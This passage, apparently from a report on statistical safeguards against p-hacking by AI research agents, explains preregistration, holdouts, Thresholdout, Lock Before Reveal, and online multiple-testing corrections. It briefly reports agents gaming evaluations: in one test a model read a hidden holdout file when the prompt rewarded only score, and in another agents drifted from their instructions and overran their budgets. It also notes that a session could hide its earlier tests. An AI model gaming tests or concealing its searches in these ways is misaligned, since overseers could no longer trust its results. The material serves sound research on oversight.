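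Vaccaro's template partly addresses this by requiring researchers to disclose how many prompts and models they tried during development. Those disclosures depend on honesty, though they could be checked against the harness's log. Registering the plan before the outcomes exist is a firmer solution. If the city had filed its plan before the twelve-month survey, no agent could have searched the survey results first.

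### Waiting for a model that does not exist yet

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) describes a way to restore this condition in studies that use a language model as a measuring instrument. A researcher might ask a model to read thousands of food diaries and judge which days were lower in calories. Because the diaries and the model already exist, the researcher can keep rewording the prompt until the answers support a favoured diet.

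Under one protocol, the researcher first settles the procedure using current models, then registers the prompts, the model settings, the rules for invalid answers, the statistical test, the dataset and a precise definition of which future models are eligible. When the first eligible model is released, the researcher runs the registered procedure on it. Nobody could have tuned the prompt to that model's quirks, so its answers serve as fresh measurements of the same texts.

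Thomas and colleagues tested the protocol on two tasks with no effect to find. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI; the true share was presumably zero. In the other, they compared 100 pairs of consecutive days in food diaries, where the second day was lower in calories about half the time. Thomas and colleagues tried 11 combinations of prompts and settings on 20 models from four companies. They counted a combination as a successful hack if it led a model to label at least 3% of the reviews as AI-written, or to choose the second day in at least 53% of the pairs.

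On the next model released, the hack failed in 17 of 23 cases (73.9%) for the reviews and 32 of 44 (72.7%) for the diaries. Thomas and colleagues also followed their own protocol, which they registered on March 25, 2026, six days before xAI released the first eligible model, Grok 4.20. Six of the seven combinations that had worked on the previous model failed on Grok 4.20. When a simulated researcher chose combinations strategically, for instance by registering the one with the strongest result so far, at least 60% of the hacks still failed.

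These rates are easier to interpret alongside the overall success rate of hacks. In the published results for the diaries, 44 of 184 usable combinations of model and settings (24%) reached 53%. Of those 44, 12 (27%) did so again on the next model. Finding a successful hack therefore gave the researcher almost no advantage on the next model, which is what the protocol is meant to achieve. For the reviews, a successful hack was about twice as likely to succeed on the next model as an average combination (26% against 12%), so some of the advantage remained.

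The 53% cut-off is lenient, because a one-sided test at the 5% level requires 59% with 100 pairs. Only two of the diary results reached 59%. The experiment is better evidence about whether a shift in the answers carries over than about how often results are falsely significant. It also covers only tasks with two possible answers.

A researcher could privately register many plans and publish whichever succeeds. Registries have some defences against this, such as blocking near-duplicate plans or making every plan public after a delay. The median wait for a new model was only about ten days in the period studied. Waiting for a new model without committing to a plan would not be enough, because four of the six models released after the registration could still be hacked with at least one combination.

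The protocol would not help with the job-training data, because a newly released model would run the registered script on the same employment records and get the same p-value as the old one. A new model provides new evidence only when the data are its own judgements.

### Splitting the data

*Sample splitting* reserves some of the city's existing data for a final test. The city randomly assigns 1,000 participants to an exploration set and withholds the other 1,000 from the agent as a *holdout*. The agent may search the exploration set without limit, then submits one specification, which the harness tests once on the holdout. Because the search had no access to the holdout data, the test keeps its 5% error rate.

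Testing only on a holdout of half the sample raises the standard error from about 2.2 to 3.1 percentage points. If the scheme raised employment by 6.2 points, a test on the holdout would detect the effect only about 51% of the time, compared with 80% for the full sample.

A holdout also becomes less reliable with reuse. If the test fails and the agent revises its specification in response, the next test on the same holdout is an outcome-dependent retry. Reuse can greatly inflate results even when each use seems harmless. In *The reusable holdout*, Dwork, Feldman and colleagues simulated an analyst trying to predict a random label from 10,000 irrelevant variables, with 10,000 records for training and 10,000 held out. The analyst used the holdout to check that each promising variable's correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, combined the best 500 variables, and measured the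 accuracy of the result on the same holdout. The reported accuracy was over 63%, although no method could have a true accuracy above 50%.

### A holdout that can answer more than once

To make a holdout last longer, Dwork and colleagues put a program called *Thresholdout* between the analyst and the data. The analyst has full access to the training set but can only send questions about the holdout. Each question has to be an average of values between 0 and 1, such as the share of participants who are under 30, won a place and have a job. For each one, Thresholdout takes these steps:

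1. It computes the average in the training set and in the holdout.
2. It compares the difference between them with a threshold, such as 1 percentage point, after adding a little random noise to the threshold.
3. If the difference is below the threshold, it returns the training average. The analyst learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
4. If the difference is larger, the training result was probably a fluke. Thresholdout returns the holdout average with some noise added, draws new noise for the threshold, and deducts one from a fixed budget.
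5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Suppose the training average is 10.0% and the holdout average is 9.4%. The agent receives 10.0%, a figure it already had. If the holdout average were 8.0%, the agent might receive 8.1% because of the added noise, and it would use up one unit of its budget. Without the noise, an agent could work out the exact holdout average by asking many slightly different questions and noting when the answer changed.

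The method is based on *differential privacy*, a technique for publishing statistics without exposing individuals. It ensures that altering any one person's record would barely change the probability of any answer. Because the agent can learn almost nothing about particular people in the holdout, it cannot fit its analysis to their peculiarities.

If the holdout is large enough, every answer is close to the truth with high probability until the budget runs out, however the analyst chooses the questions. Hardt (2015), one of the method's inventors, explains in *The reusable holdout* that the number of uses grows roughly with the square of the holdout's size. That rate applies only to questions that expose a fluke, where the training and holdout sets disagree. Questions on which the two sets agree use so little of the budget that their number can grow exponentially with the holdout's size.

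The guarantee is of little use for a study with 2,000 participants. Suppose an agent wants to ask 100 questions with a budget of ten, and wants 95% confidence that all the answers are within 5 points of the truth. The formula in the main theorem of Dwork and colleagues then requires about 55 million holdout records, compared with about 1,700 for a list of 100 questions fixed in advance. This bound is very conservative, and in the simulation above Thresholdout prevented the false accuracy with only 10,000 holdout records. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) also notes that reusing a benchmark often does less harm in practice than worst-case theory predicts. Still, the simulated answers could be off by about 4 points, which would obscure most effects the city cares about.

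### A logged search with a final test

Most researchers who hold data back will use the simpler version, in which nobody uses the holdout until the search has ended. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026) gives a worked example. The task was to combine the predictions of 23 professional forecasters into a better forecast of euro-area economic growth, and a simple average of such predictions is notoriously hard to beat.

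Shin gave Claude Code (running Opus 4.6) a folder with four files. The first contained written instructions and a budget of roughly 200 experiments. The second was an evaluator that the agent was not allowed to edit, which fed past data to the agent's script and returned the forecast error for 2000 to 2016. The third was the script, the only part of the analysis the agent could change. The fourth was a log of every attempt, including crashes and discarded ideas. The agent edited the script, ran the evaluator, recorded the score and kept the change only if the score improved.

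Shin assembled the data for 2017 to 2025 after the searches had finished, so the agent had no holdout file to find. The table compares each final script's forecast error with that of the simple average.

| Search | Experiments | Error on the search data | Error on the holdout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | 232 | 14.2% lower | 5.5% lower |
| Run 2 | 228 | 49.0% lower | 18.9% lower |
| Run 3 | 201 | 19.2% lower | 8.9% higher |

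Every improvement shrank on new data, and one disappeared. Run 3 looked better than Run 1 on the search data, so anyone choosing between them by those scores alone would have picked the wrong script. The holdout has only 36 quarters, and neither of the two remaining improvements is statistically significant (one-sided p = 0.18 and 0.13). Anyone who now picks Run 2 because it did best on the holdout is also selecting by result, though only among three runs.

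The limits that Shin built into the files were more effective than those written in prose. The agent was instructed not to combine the chosen method with others, but also encouraged to try radical ideas if progress stalled. All three runs drifted towards other methods, as the log showed. All three also exceeded the budget of about 200 experiments, because the controlling script counted experiments only before starting a new session.

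A holdout can also leak through the model's training. Opus 4.6 may have already learned about economic growth after 2016, even though the figures were not in the folder. Shin therefore calls the holdout a guardrail rather than proof. This risk would be much lower with the city's unpublished employment records.

### Locking each analysis before its data arrive

Splitting the data means that the part used for the search is left out of the final estimate. *Lock Before Reveal*, a method He and colleagues developed, includes every participant in the final estimate. It divides the data into batches and fixes the analysis of each batch before revealing that batch's data, so the results of one batch can influence only the analysis of later ones.

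The city could divide its 2,000 participants at random into ten batches of 200 and keep the results out of the agent's reach. The outcome, the sample and the overall comparison are fixed. The agent searches only for a better covariate adjustment, by writing programs that turn older records, such as past employment, into predictions of who will have a job. Each round has four steps:

1. **Propose.** The agent suggests new programs. It skips this step in the first round, which uses a program written before any results were available.
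2. **Lock.** The system fits prediction models to the data released so far, both with and without the new programs, and freezes them all.
3. **Reveal.** The system opens the next batch and scores each participant with the current models, leaving out the new programs. It never revises these scores.
4. **Reward.** The system checks whether each new program would have improved the predictions for this batch. Programs that would have helped join the analysis from the next batch onwards.

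Each participant's score combines a predicted effect with a correction for the error in the prediction. Let m₁ be the person's predicted chance of having a job with a place in the scheme and m₀ the predicted chance without one. Let Y be 1 if the person actually has a job and 0 if not, let A be 1 if they won a place and 0 if not, and let e be the probability of winning a place, here one half. Then

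score = m₁ − m₀ + A(Y − m₁)/e − (1 − A)(Y − m₀)/(1 − e)

The estimated effect is the average score over all N participants. If batch t has n participants and the variance of their scores is s², the squared standard error is the sum of n × s² over all batches, divided by N².

The correction works even when the predictions are bad. For someone who would be out of work with or without the scheme, the true effect is zero. If the model wrongly predicts a 70% chance of a job with a place on the scheme and 50% without one, this person's score is 0.2 − 0.7/0.5 = −1.2 if they win a place and 0.2 + 0.5/0.5 = +1.2 if they don't. Each happens half the time, so the average score is zero, which equals the true effect.

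Let Y₁ be the person's outcome with a place and Y₀ the outcome without one. Averaged over the lottery, the third term of the score equals Y₁ − m₁ and the last equals −(Y₀ − m₀). The predictions m₁ and m₀ cancel, leaving Y₁ − Y₀, the true effect on that person.

The calculation treats m₁ and m₀ as fixed while the lottery varies, so the agent must lock its predictions for each batch before seeing who won and who found work. Otherwise, it could favour predictions that happened to push the estimate up. With the predictions locked, the average score in the next batch is centred on the true effect there, whatever the agent learned from earlier batches, and so is the average over all batches. This makes the estimate *unbiased* (correct on average) under any search strategy. The confidence interval is only approximate and becomes reliable in large samples.

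### How well the lock worked

In the experiments with no true effect, the eleven models produced false positives 6.8% of the time under Lock Before Reveal, compared with 11.1% when they searched the complete data and 7.5% for their first analyses. Rates for individual models under the lock ranged from 5.4% to 7.9%. The lock removed the increase caused by searching. The models could still see running estimates and p-values after each round, so the protection did not depend on hiding them.

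The protection came from the order of events. When He and colleagues used the complete data to pick the most significant of the same programs, the false-positive rate rose back to between 8.8% and 12.1%. Someone with access to the complete data can therefore undo the protection afterwards, so the lock has to cover reporting as well as the search.

The method also made estimates more precise. Across twelve models and ten tasks with a known effect, the confidence intervals were 13% to 17% narrower than with no adjustment. The average reduction of about 15% is equivalent to adding roughly 40% more participants. Ordinary sample splitting, with three batches for the search and seven for the estimate, made the intervals 2% to 7% wider than with no adjustment, because losing the search data widened them more than the better adjustment narrowed them.

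Most of the gain, however, came from the first program each model wrote, before it saw any outcomes. These programs narrowed the intervals by about 11% on average. A city that wanted a simple procedure could have the agent write one such program, lock it and skip the search.

The guarantee requires researchers to know each participant's probability of treatment, which a lottery provides but most surveys and historical records do not. Vitamin D levels, for example, are not randomly assigned, so Lock Before Reveal could not have settled the dispute between the two agents in the health survey. The guarantee also requires that the data arrive in batches or that a harness hold the data and release them in batches. In their main experiments, He and colleagues also used earlier data from randomized participants to fit the first prediction models.

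The question has to stay the same in every batch. If the agent studied employment at twelve months in one batch and at six months in the next, the final average would mix two different effects. Lock Before Reveal therefore lets the agent search freely for ways to make the estimate more precise, but does not let it search for a finding.

### Does locking stop discovery?

Hardt objects that preregistration is generally too restrictive, because real analysis adapts to what the analyst finds, and argues that attempts to limit what data scientists do are bound to fail. The objection has some merit, because the people who designed the job-training scheme may not have thought about its effect on people under 30, which a plan to test only the overall effect would not reveal.

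A locked analysis limits only what the city can claim as a tested result. The agent can run the planned test first and then explore freely, provided it labels what it finds as exploratory and someone tests the interesting parts on new data. Fa and Culjak recommend treating everything an agent finds in existing data as a hypothesis until an experiment confirms it. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) similarly requires that when agents propose changes to themselves, each proposal be frozen before anyone collects the new sample used to evaluate it.

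For the city, this would mean a second lottery limited to people under 30, with employment at six months as the only outcome. If the true effect were the reported 8 points, about 1,200 participants would give 80% power. But estimates from a search are usually too large, so the city should plan for a smaller effect. Detecting a 4-point effect with the same power would take about 4,800 participants.

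New data can be expensive to collect, and sometimes there is no way to get any. A researcher studying one past rise in the minimum wage, for example, cannot repeat it. The nearest substitute is then to hold back part of the existing data before the agent begins its search, which is no longer possible once the agent has seen all the data.

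## How can retries be counted and corrected for as they happen?

The city can let the agent search and demand stronger evidence with each test, instead of locking the analysis. The harness has to count the tests and set the cut-offs. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that do research, notes that these systems compute p-values automatically but have no comparable mechanism for deciding whether to correct them for multiple tests.

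### When the list of tests is known

Suppose a region runs five job schemes, each with its own lottery, and an agent tests each scheme once. Four of the five p-values are below 0.05. The table compares the p-values with the cut-offs from three standard corrections.

| Rank | p-value | Bonferroni cut-off | Holm cut-off | Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.004 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
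| 2 | 0.011 | 0.010 | 0.0125 | 0.020 |
| 3 | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.0167 | 0.030 |
| 4 | 0.045 | 0.010 | 0.025 | 0.040 |
| 5 | 0.300 | 0.010 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Significant results | 4 (uncorrected) | 1 | 2 | 3 |

The **Bonferroni** correction divides the 0.05 significance threshold by the number of tests, M. *Dealing with multiple testing* (Pawitan and Sjölander, 2020) gives a short proof that this limits the risk of a false positive across all the tests. If M₀ of the M null hypotheses are true, the chance of rejecting at least one of them is at most M₀ × 0.05/M, which cannot exceed 0.05.

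**Holm's method** checks p-values from smallest to largest and stops at the first one above its cut-off. With m tests, the cut-off at rank j is 0.05/(m − j + 1), a rule that *AgentAssay* (2026) applies to software tests of AI agents. If M₀ of the null hypotheses are true, at least M₀ hypotheses remain when the method reaches the first true one, because it has rejected only false ones so far. The cut-off at that point is therefore at most 0.05/M₀, and the chance that any of the M₀ true null hypotheses has a p-value that small is at most 5%. Holm therefore limits the chance of any false positive to 5%, as Bonferroni does, and its rising cut-offs mean it never finds fewer effects.

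**Benjamini-Hochberg** finds the highest rank j at which the p-value is at most 0.05 × j/m and accepts every result up to that rank, which here is rank 3. If the second and third p-values had been 0.021 and 0.025, the second result would still have been accepted, even though its p-value was above the 0.020 cut-off, because the third would have met its own cut-off.

Bonferroni and Holm limit the chance of at least one false positive, while Benjamini-Hochberg limits the false discovery rate, which is the average share of findings that are false. When no effect is real, the two rates are equal, because any list of findings is then entirely false. They differ when some effects are real. Suppose an agent tests ten obvious effects, all with p-values near zero, and five effects that don't exist. Benjamini-Hochberg gives about a 17% chance of at least one false positive, compared with 5% under Holm,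 but on average less than 2% of its list is false. If the agent leaves the obvious findings out of its report and leads with the surprising one, that average no longer applies to what the reader sees.

None of these methods would have counted the hypothetical agent's result for people under 30 as significant. The result's p-value of 0.03, multiplied by four attempts, is 0.12.

### Using the correlation between tries

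Bonferroni tightens the threshold as much for a test that nearly repeats an earlier one as for an unrelated test. In 1993, Peter Westfall and Stanley Young described a correction that accounts for this overlap. It works like the shuffling test suggested earlier for 12 specifications. After each shuffle of the training places, the harness reruns every logged specification and keeps only the largest absolute test statistic. The corrected p-value for a real result is the share of shuffles in which that statistic was at least as large as the real result's absolute statistic.

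Similar specifications produce similar statistics in each shuffle, so adding a near copy barely raises the largest statistic. For example, attempts 1 and 2 on the job-training data differ only in their control variables. If results at six and twelve months have a correlation of about 0.5, the corrected p-value for attempt 4 would be about 0.08 instead of 0.12.

Halbert White's *reality check*, published in 2000, applies the same idea to forecasts. It resamples past periods to estimate how much the best of many forecasting methods would beat a benchmark by luck. It was designed for searches like those run by Shin's agents, which each compared more than 200 scripts with a simple average of forecasts.

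### When nobody knows how long the search will last

An agent with an open-ended task has no fixed number of tests to divide the 0.05 threshold by. Dividing by the number of tests so far doesn't keep the overall false positive rate at 5%, because the cut-offs (0.05, 0.025, 0.0167 and so on) add up to more than 0.05. With independent tests and no real effects, the chance of at least one false positive is 10.1% after four tests and 13.8% after ten, and it keeps growing.

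The harness can instead fix in advance an endless list of cut-offs that adds up to 0.05. One such list is

α_i = 0.05 × 6/(π² i²)

for the i-th test. The fractions 1/i² add up to π²/6, so the cut-offs add up to exactly 0.05. The first four are 0.0304, 0.0076, 0.0034 and 0.0019. The attempts on the job-training data, with p-values of 0.41, 0.34, 0.08 and 0.03, would all have failed. The last would have narrowly passed had it come first, so this budget rewards an agent for starting with its most important question.

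The cut-offs soon become tiny. The first four tests use 87% of the budget, and the hundredth needs a p-value of about 0.000003 to count as significant. *Dynamic Algorithms for Online Multiple Testing* (2020) uses the term "alpha-death" for the point at which a procedure can detect almost nothing.

As with a cap on tries, the 5% limit holds only if the agent learns nothing from a failed test except that it failed.

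### Repeated looks at growing data

Group-sequential designs, common in clinical trials, set cut-offs for repeating one test as data arrive. These cut-offs can be less strict than Bonferroni's because the correlation between the repeated tests is known in advance. Suppose the city enrols its 2,000 participants in five groups of 400 and tests after each group.

| Participants so far | Pocock cut-off | O'Brien-Fleming cut-off |
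|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.016 | 0.000005 |
| 800 | 0.016 | 0.0013 |
| 1,200 | 0.016 | 0.008 |
| 1,600 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 2,000 | 0.016 | 0.041 |

Pocock's design and O'Brien and Fleming's design both keep the overall false-positive rate at 5%, while a Bonferroni correction would require a significance threshold of 0.01 at every look. Pocock's design makes it easier to stop early, and O'Brien and Fleming's reserves most of that 5% for the test on the full sample.

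Pawitan and Sjölander give an example of how odd such corrections can seem. A scientist tests 100 samples and gets p = 0.036. If the result had not been significant, the scientist would have collected 100 more samples and tested again. A plan with two possible tests requires a cut-off of about 0.029 for each, so the result is not significant, even though the scientist never ran the second test.

### A budget that discoveries refill

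A research agent may test a long stream of separate hypotheses, such as one new scheme after another. Benjamini-Hochberg doesn't suit this because it needs all the p-values at once, as *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (Robertson, Wason and Ramdas, 2022) explains. With *online* methods, the agent can decide whether to reject each hypothesis as it arrives.

Foster and Stine's *Alpha-Investing* treats the error budget as wealth that each test reduces and each discovery adds to. The method limits the expected number of false discoveries divided by the expected number of all discoveries, which is a slightly weaker guarantee than controlling the false discovery rate.

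Sargsyan (2025), in *Structural Enforcement of Statistical Rigor in AI-Driven Discovery*, built a later version called LORD into software for AI research agents. The cut-off for test t is

α_t = γ_t × W₀ + (0.05 − W₀) × (sum of γ_(t − τ) over all earlier discoveries, where τ is the number of the test that made each one)

W₀ is the starting budget, here 0.005. The γ's are fixed weights that sum to 1, beginning with 0.0535 and 0.0116.

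In Sargsyan's worked example, the first cut-off is 0.0535 × 0.005, or 0.00027. The first p-value, 0.00009, is below it and counts as a discovery, which raises the second cut-off to 0.0116 × 0.005 + 0.0535 × 0.045, or 0.00247. Without the discovery, the second cut-off would have been 0.00006. The second p-value, 0.048, is above its cut-off, and the third cut-off falls to 0.00057.

Sargsyan simulated 2,000 hypotheses, of which 10% were real effects. Testing each at 0.05 without correction found 64% of the real effects with a false discovery rate of 41%, or about 128 real and 90 false discoveries. Correcting with LORD found 29% of the real effects with a false discovery rate of 1.1%, or about 58 real discoveries and one false one. LORD was much stricter than its 5% target required, which caused the agent to miss more real effects.

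The budget also works only if the p-values are valid. In one demonstration, an agent tried five ways to improve a program that classifies wines. A common but faulty test treated overlapping slices of the data as independent and gave three p-values below 0.0001, which passed even LORD's cut-offs. A valid test on separate data found nothing significant. On data with no real effect, the faulty test gave false positives 37% of the time.

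Sargsyan's software therefore prevents the agent from controlling either the budget or the test. The software cannot run a test without updating the budget, and it gives each hypothesis its own slice of held-back data. To check whether a model would try to read that data directly, Sargsyan gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the file's location. Under an ordinary prompt, the model never tried. When the prompt rewarded only a high score and told the model to load any such data it could find, every working program it wrote read the file. None could read it when the operating system hid it, but the research software does not yet use this protection automatically.

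The separate slices matter because LORD's guarantee assumes that the p-value of each true null hypothesis is independent of the others (Javanmard and Montanari, *Online Rules for Control of False Discovery Rate and False Discovery Exceedance*, 2016). *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (2021) extends the guarantee to some positively correlated tests. Neither result covers an agent that reruns a test on the same 2,000 people and uses what it saw to choose the next specification.

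### Combining e-values

An e-value, the betting-style measure of evidence introduced earlier, makes it possible to add up moderate evidence from several tests. One way to turn a p-value into an e-value is

e = 0.5/√p

This conversion from p-values to e-values is valid because the e-value averages 1 over all p-values between 0 and 1. P-values below 0.25 give e-values above 1, which strengthen the case against the null hypothesis, and larger p-values weaken it.

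Suppose three cities each run a lottery for the same scheme, one after another, and get p-values of 0.04, 0.01 and 0.03. The e-values are 2.5, 5 and 2.9, and their product is 36. This exceeds the threshold of 20 for the 5% level, though no single e-value comes close. All three results would have failed under the shrinking budget above, because it requires one strong result and does not combine several moderate ones.

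E-values can be multiplied if each one averages at most 1 *given everything that came before*. The second e-value then multiplies the first by at most 1 on average, whatever the first was, so the product also averages at most 1. The cities can stop after any result, or run another lottery because the last one looked promising, without breaking the guarantee.

Reruns on the same data do break the method. If the agent gets p = 0.04 and runs the identical script three more times, it multiplies four values of 2.5 together and reaches 39 with no new evidence. An agent willing to repeat itself indefinitely could get any result with p below 0.25 past the threshold, for a false-positive rate of 25%. Changing the control variables each time would have nearly the same effect.

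*E-values* (2019) points out that *averaging* e-values is safe however strongly they are correlated, because if each has an expected value of at most 1 under the null hypothesis, so does their average. The four attempts on the job-training data give e-values of 0.8, 0.9, 1.8 and 2.9, which average 1.6. Averaging is cautious, since the average can reach 20 only if at least one e-value does. To let the agent stop after any test, the harness can fix the weights in advance, for example 6/(π² i²) for the i-th test, and add up the weighted e-values. This total never falls, so stopping early cannot inflate it.

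E-values can also replace p-values in an online procedure. *Online multiple testing with e-values* (2023) introduces one called e-LOND, which controls the false discovery rate under any dependence between the e-values. With the weights above, the first test would need an e-value of 33. The second would need 132, or 66 if the first had been a discovery.

"Any dependence" still does not cover an agent that picks a test by looking at its result. Guo (2026), in *Evidence-Gated Research*, simulated a system that proposes changes to a model and adopts those that pass a test. When the system fixed each change before seeing the test data, a useless change passed an e-value threshold of 20 in 0.052% of trials. When it used the same test data to choose the best of 64 variants and to test that variant, the rate was 3.8%, about 73 times higher. Testing the chosen variant on fresh data lowered the rate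 to 0.063%. The 3.8% is still below the 5% that a threshold of 20 allows, but only because this e-value was already very conservative.

Guo also shows why the count must cover the whole search. When the system applied a valid test to one useless change after another without correction, it had a 99.9% chance of adopting at least one by the 500th. Later proposals then build on each wrongly adopted change.

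### POPPER, an agent that accumulates evidence

Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, built these ideas into a system called POPPER. It takes a broad hypothesis, such as "gene ZAP70 regulates the production of interleukin-2" (a signalling protein in the immune system), and repeats the following steps:

1. A *design agent* proposes something measurable that should be true if the hypothesis is right. It sees the names of the tables and columns and the earlier p-values, but not the data.
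2. A *relevance checker*, also a language model, rejects proposals that don't bear on the hypothesis.
3. An *execution agent* writes and runs the analysis and returns a p-value.
4. The system converts the p-value into an e-value and multiplies it into the running total.
5. It stops and accepts the hypothesis once the total reaches 1/α, or gives up after a set number of tests.

Huang and colleagues set α at 0.1, so the total had to reach 10. For ZAP70, the first test gave p = 1.0 and a total of 0.5. The second gave p = 0.0088 and raised the total to 2.67. The third produced no p-value. The fourth gave p = 0.00047 and a final total of 30.8, which implies that the system cautiously counted the failed third test as p = 1.

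The researchers measured the false-positive rate by shuffling the columns of their datasets. They used two sets of gene hypotheses, with up to five tests each, and DiscoveryBench, a collection of research questions from six fields, with up to three.

| | DiscoveryBench | Interleukin-2 genes | Interferon-gamma genes |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positives, POPPER | 10.3% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| False positives, Fisher's method for combining p-values | 31.1% | 26.4% | 17.3% |
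| False positives, POPPER without the relevance checker | 13.4% | 34.0% | 30.0% |
| Real effects found, POPPER | 63.8% | 58.0% | 59.1% |

POPPER's false positive rate stayed at or near its 10% limit, but it should have been much lower. If every p-value were valid given the earlier ones, and the system used the conversion 0.5/√p that fits the ZAP70 figures, the combined e-value would reach 10 within three tests at most 1.5% of the time, and within five tests at most 3.5%. The higher actual rates suggest that many individual tests were unsound, irrelevant or too dependent on one another, and that the caution built into e-values offset most of the effect.

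That margin can disappear with a weaker model. The results above come from Claude Sonnet 3.5, a model from 2024. With Claude Haiku 3.5, false positives rose to 23% on DiscoveryBench and 78% on the interleukin-2 genes. The mathematics was the same, but its results are valid only if the agent supplies valid p-values.

POPPER also counts only finished tests. The execution agent can look at its output, check the assumptions and refine its approach before it returns a p-value. If it refines only when the p-value is high, each refinement is an uncounted retry. Huang and colleagues found no p-hacking in the logs of 128 failed runs, although a language model did most of the reading.

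The guarantee covers one hypothesis at a time. For multiple hypotheses, Huang and colleagues suggest dividing α by the number of hypotheses, or passing the final e-values to a procedure that controls the false discovery rate.

### What the count has to include

A harness can count every test an agent runs, including those inside a loop or in an earlier session. It is harder to count tests that the agent would have run if the data had looked different.

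Cut-offs fixed in advance solve part of this problem. Under the shrinking budget, an agent's first test has to meet the same cut-off whether the agent would have stopped after a failure or tried fifty more tests, so nobody needs to know its intentions. A correction based on the final log doesn't account for tests the agent would have run after a failure. If the agent stops at its first success, the log may contain only one test, and no correction would be applied.

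No budget accounts for the choices an agent makes by looking at the data. If the agent plots forty subgroups and tests the largest gap, the budget counts only one test. Gunsilius and colleagues describe agents as searching an "implicit space of estimators". Nobody has listed those estimators, so the harness has no count to divide the significance threshold by. The harness can show the agent only pass or fail, or count each plot and table as a test, but either makes the agent less useful.

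Splitting the work between analysts can also hide how many tests were run. Pawitan and Sjölander discuss a cancer drug study that compared ten patient characteristics. The smallest p-value was 0.007, for a measure of how well patients function, and the Bonferroni correction raised it to 0.07. If the researchers had given only that measure to another group, the second group could have reported 0.007 as the result of its single test. An agent session can hide its earlier tests in the same way by passing its best variable to a new session with an empty log.

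### The case against correcting

Some researchers think routine correction for multiple tests does more harm than good. The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman argued in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* (1990) that it reduces false positives but misses more real effects. He also rejected its premise that chance is the first explanation for whatever researchers observe, which he called the "universal null hypothesis". He argued that nature follows regular laws and that scientists should be willing to explore leads that may turn out to be wrong. *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments* adds that the meaning of a finding should not depend on how many other tests someone ran, and recommends simply describing which tests were done and why.

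Frane replied that Bonferroni does not assume that every null hypothesis is true. As the proof above shows, it limits the error rate no matter how many of them are true, and it supports a separate statement about each hypothesis.

Rubin (2024) argues in *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections* that the need for a correction depends on the claim being made. A researcher who tests whether men and women differ in their attitudes to biology, chemistry and physics needs no correction if they draw a separate conclusion about each subject, but needs one if they would announce a difference in attitudes to science when any one of the three tests is significant. The invented agent's report is worded as a separate claim about people under 30. But the city asked whether the scheme raised employment, and the agent would have answered yes if any of its four attempts had been significant, so by Rubin's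 rule its answer to that question needs a correction.

*Why we (usually) don't have to worry about multiple comparisons* (Gelman, Hill and Yajima, 2009) proposes replacing correction with a *multilevel model*, which estimates all the effects together and pulls each one towards the overall average, most strongly where there is little data. Gelman, Hill and Yajima argue that effects in social science are rarely exactly zero, so the errors that matter are getting an effect's direction or size wrong. They simulated comparisons between eight schools whose true effects differed only slightly. Ordinary tests found at least one significant difference in 47% of the simulations, and only 63% of the significant differences had the right sign. The multilevel model found at least one significant difference in 5% of the simulations, and 89% of its significant differences had the right sign.

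For the job-training data, suppose the true effects in different age groups typically vary by 2 points around the overall gap of 3.5 points at six months. The model would shrink the estimate for people under 30 from 8 points to about 4.5. That is a large improvement, but the true effect is zero, and the model does not account for the agent switching to six months because twelve months looked worse. It also needs the results for every group, not just the one the agent reported. Gelman and colleagues acknowledge that these models are harder to build when the comparisons mix different outcomes, treatments and subgroups, as an agent's search often does.

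They also accept that correction may be appropriate when a researcher is searching for significance. Their example is a study that reported that attractive parents have more daughters (p = 0.015). They counted about 20 comparisons the researcher could have made, which gives a Bonferroni cut-off of 0.0025. Real differences in sex ratios are tiny, so a null hypothesis of no effect was close to the truth.

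Bonferroni correction also makes a study miss more real effects, and how many more depends on the search. In a study with 80% power for one test, it reduces the power of each test to about 59% with five tests and 41% with twenty. In the earlier example of 1,000 possible effects, of which 100 are real, running ten independent tests of each, Bonferroni cuts the false positives from 361 to 44. If each real effect is present in all ten of its tests, the correction misses almost none of them, because ten chances at 50% power will nearly always find an effect. If each is present in only one test, the study will catch 50 of the real effects instead of 80.

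Whether it is worth losing 30 real effects to avoid 317 false ones depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Rothman's advice suits a field where promising leads are scarce and someone will check them. Pawitan and Sjölander describe how genetics moved to a stricter cut-off instead. For about two decades, researchers tested one suspected gene at a time, and few of their findings held up. When studies became able to test a million genetic variants together, the field accepted a cut-off of 0.00000005, which is 0.05 divided by a million. An agent that runs hundreds of specifications in an afternoon is closer to modern genetics, because it produces leads faster than anyone can check them.

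## Can a result be corrected after an uncontrolled search?

Suppose the city took no precautions. It has one report that the scheme raised employment among people under 30 (p = 0.03), but no reliable count of the analyses behind it. It cannot afford a second lottery, but it still has the data, the original request and the agent, which can start again with no memory of what it found.

### Why older methods need to know how the search worked

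*Selective inference* is the branch of statistics that tests claims on the same data that suggested them. Fithian, Sun and Taylor (2014), in *Optimal Inference After Model Selection*, sum up its aim as "The answer must be valid, given that the question was asked." In their example, scientists measure many quantities, each with a standard error of 1, and test only those that come out more than 1 away from zero. When a tested quantity is truly zero, the usual cut-off of 1.96 gives a false positive 16% of the time. Raising the cut-off to 2.41 brings the rate back to 5%, but calculating that cut-off requires knowing the exact rule used to choose what to test.

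The method in *Valid post-selection inference* (Berk, Brown and colleagues, 2013) doesn't require knowing the rule used to choose the model, but it does require a fixed list of variables. It widens the confidence intervals enough to cover every coefficient in every model that an analyst could build from the list, so the intervals hold however the analyst chose the model, even by eye. Ten variables can produce 5,120 different coefficients, so the intervals may be much wider than one chosen model needs. *Valid Post-selection Inference in Assumption-lean Linear Regression* (2018) proves that intervals hold for every possible way of choosing a model only if they cover all the models at once, so this caution is unavoidable when the rule is unknown.

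With an AI agent, the city has neither a written rule nor a complete list, because the rule is implicit in a language model's billions of parameters and the agent can invent subgroups and outcomes that nobody thought to list.

### The selection multiplier

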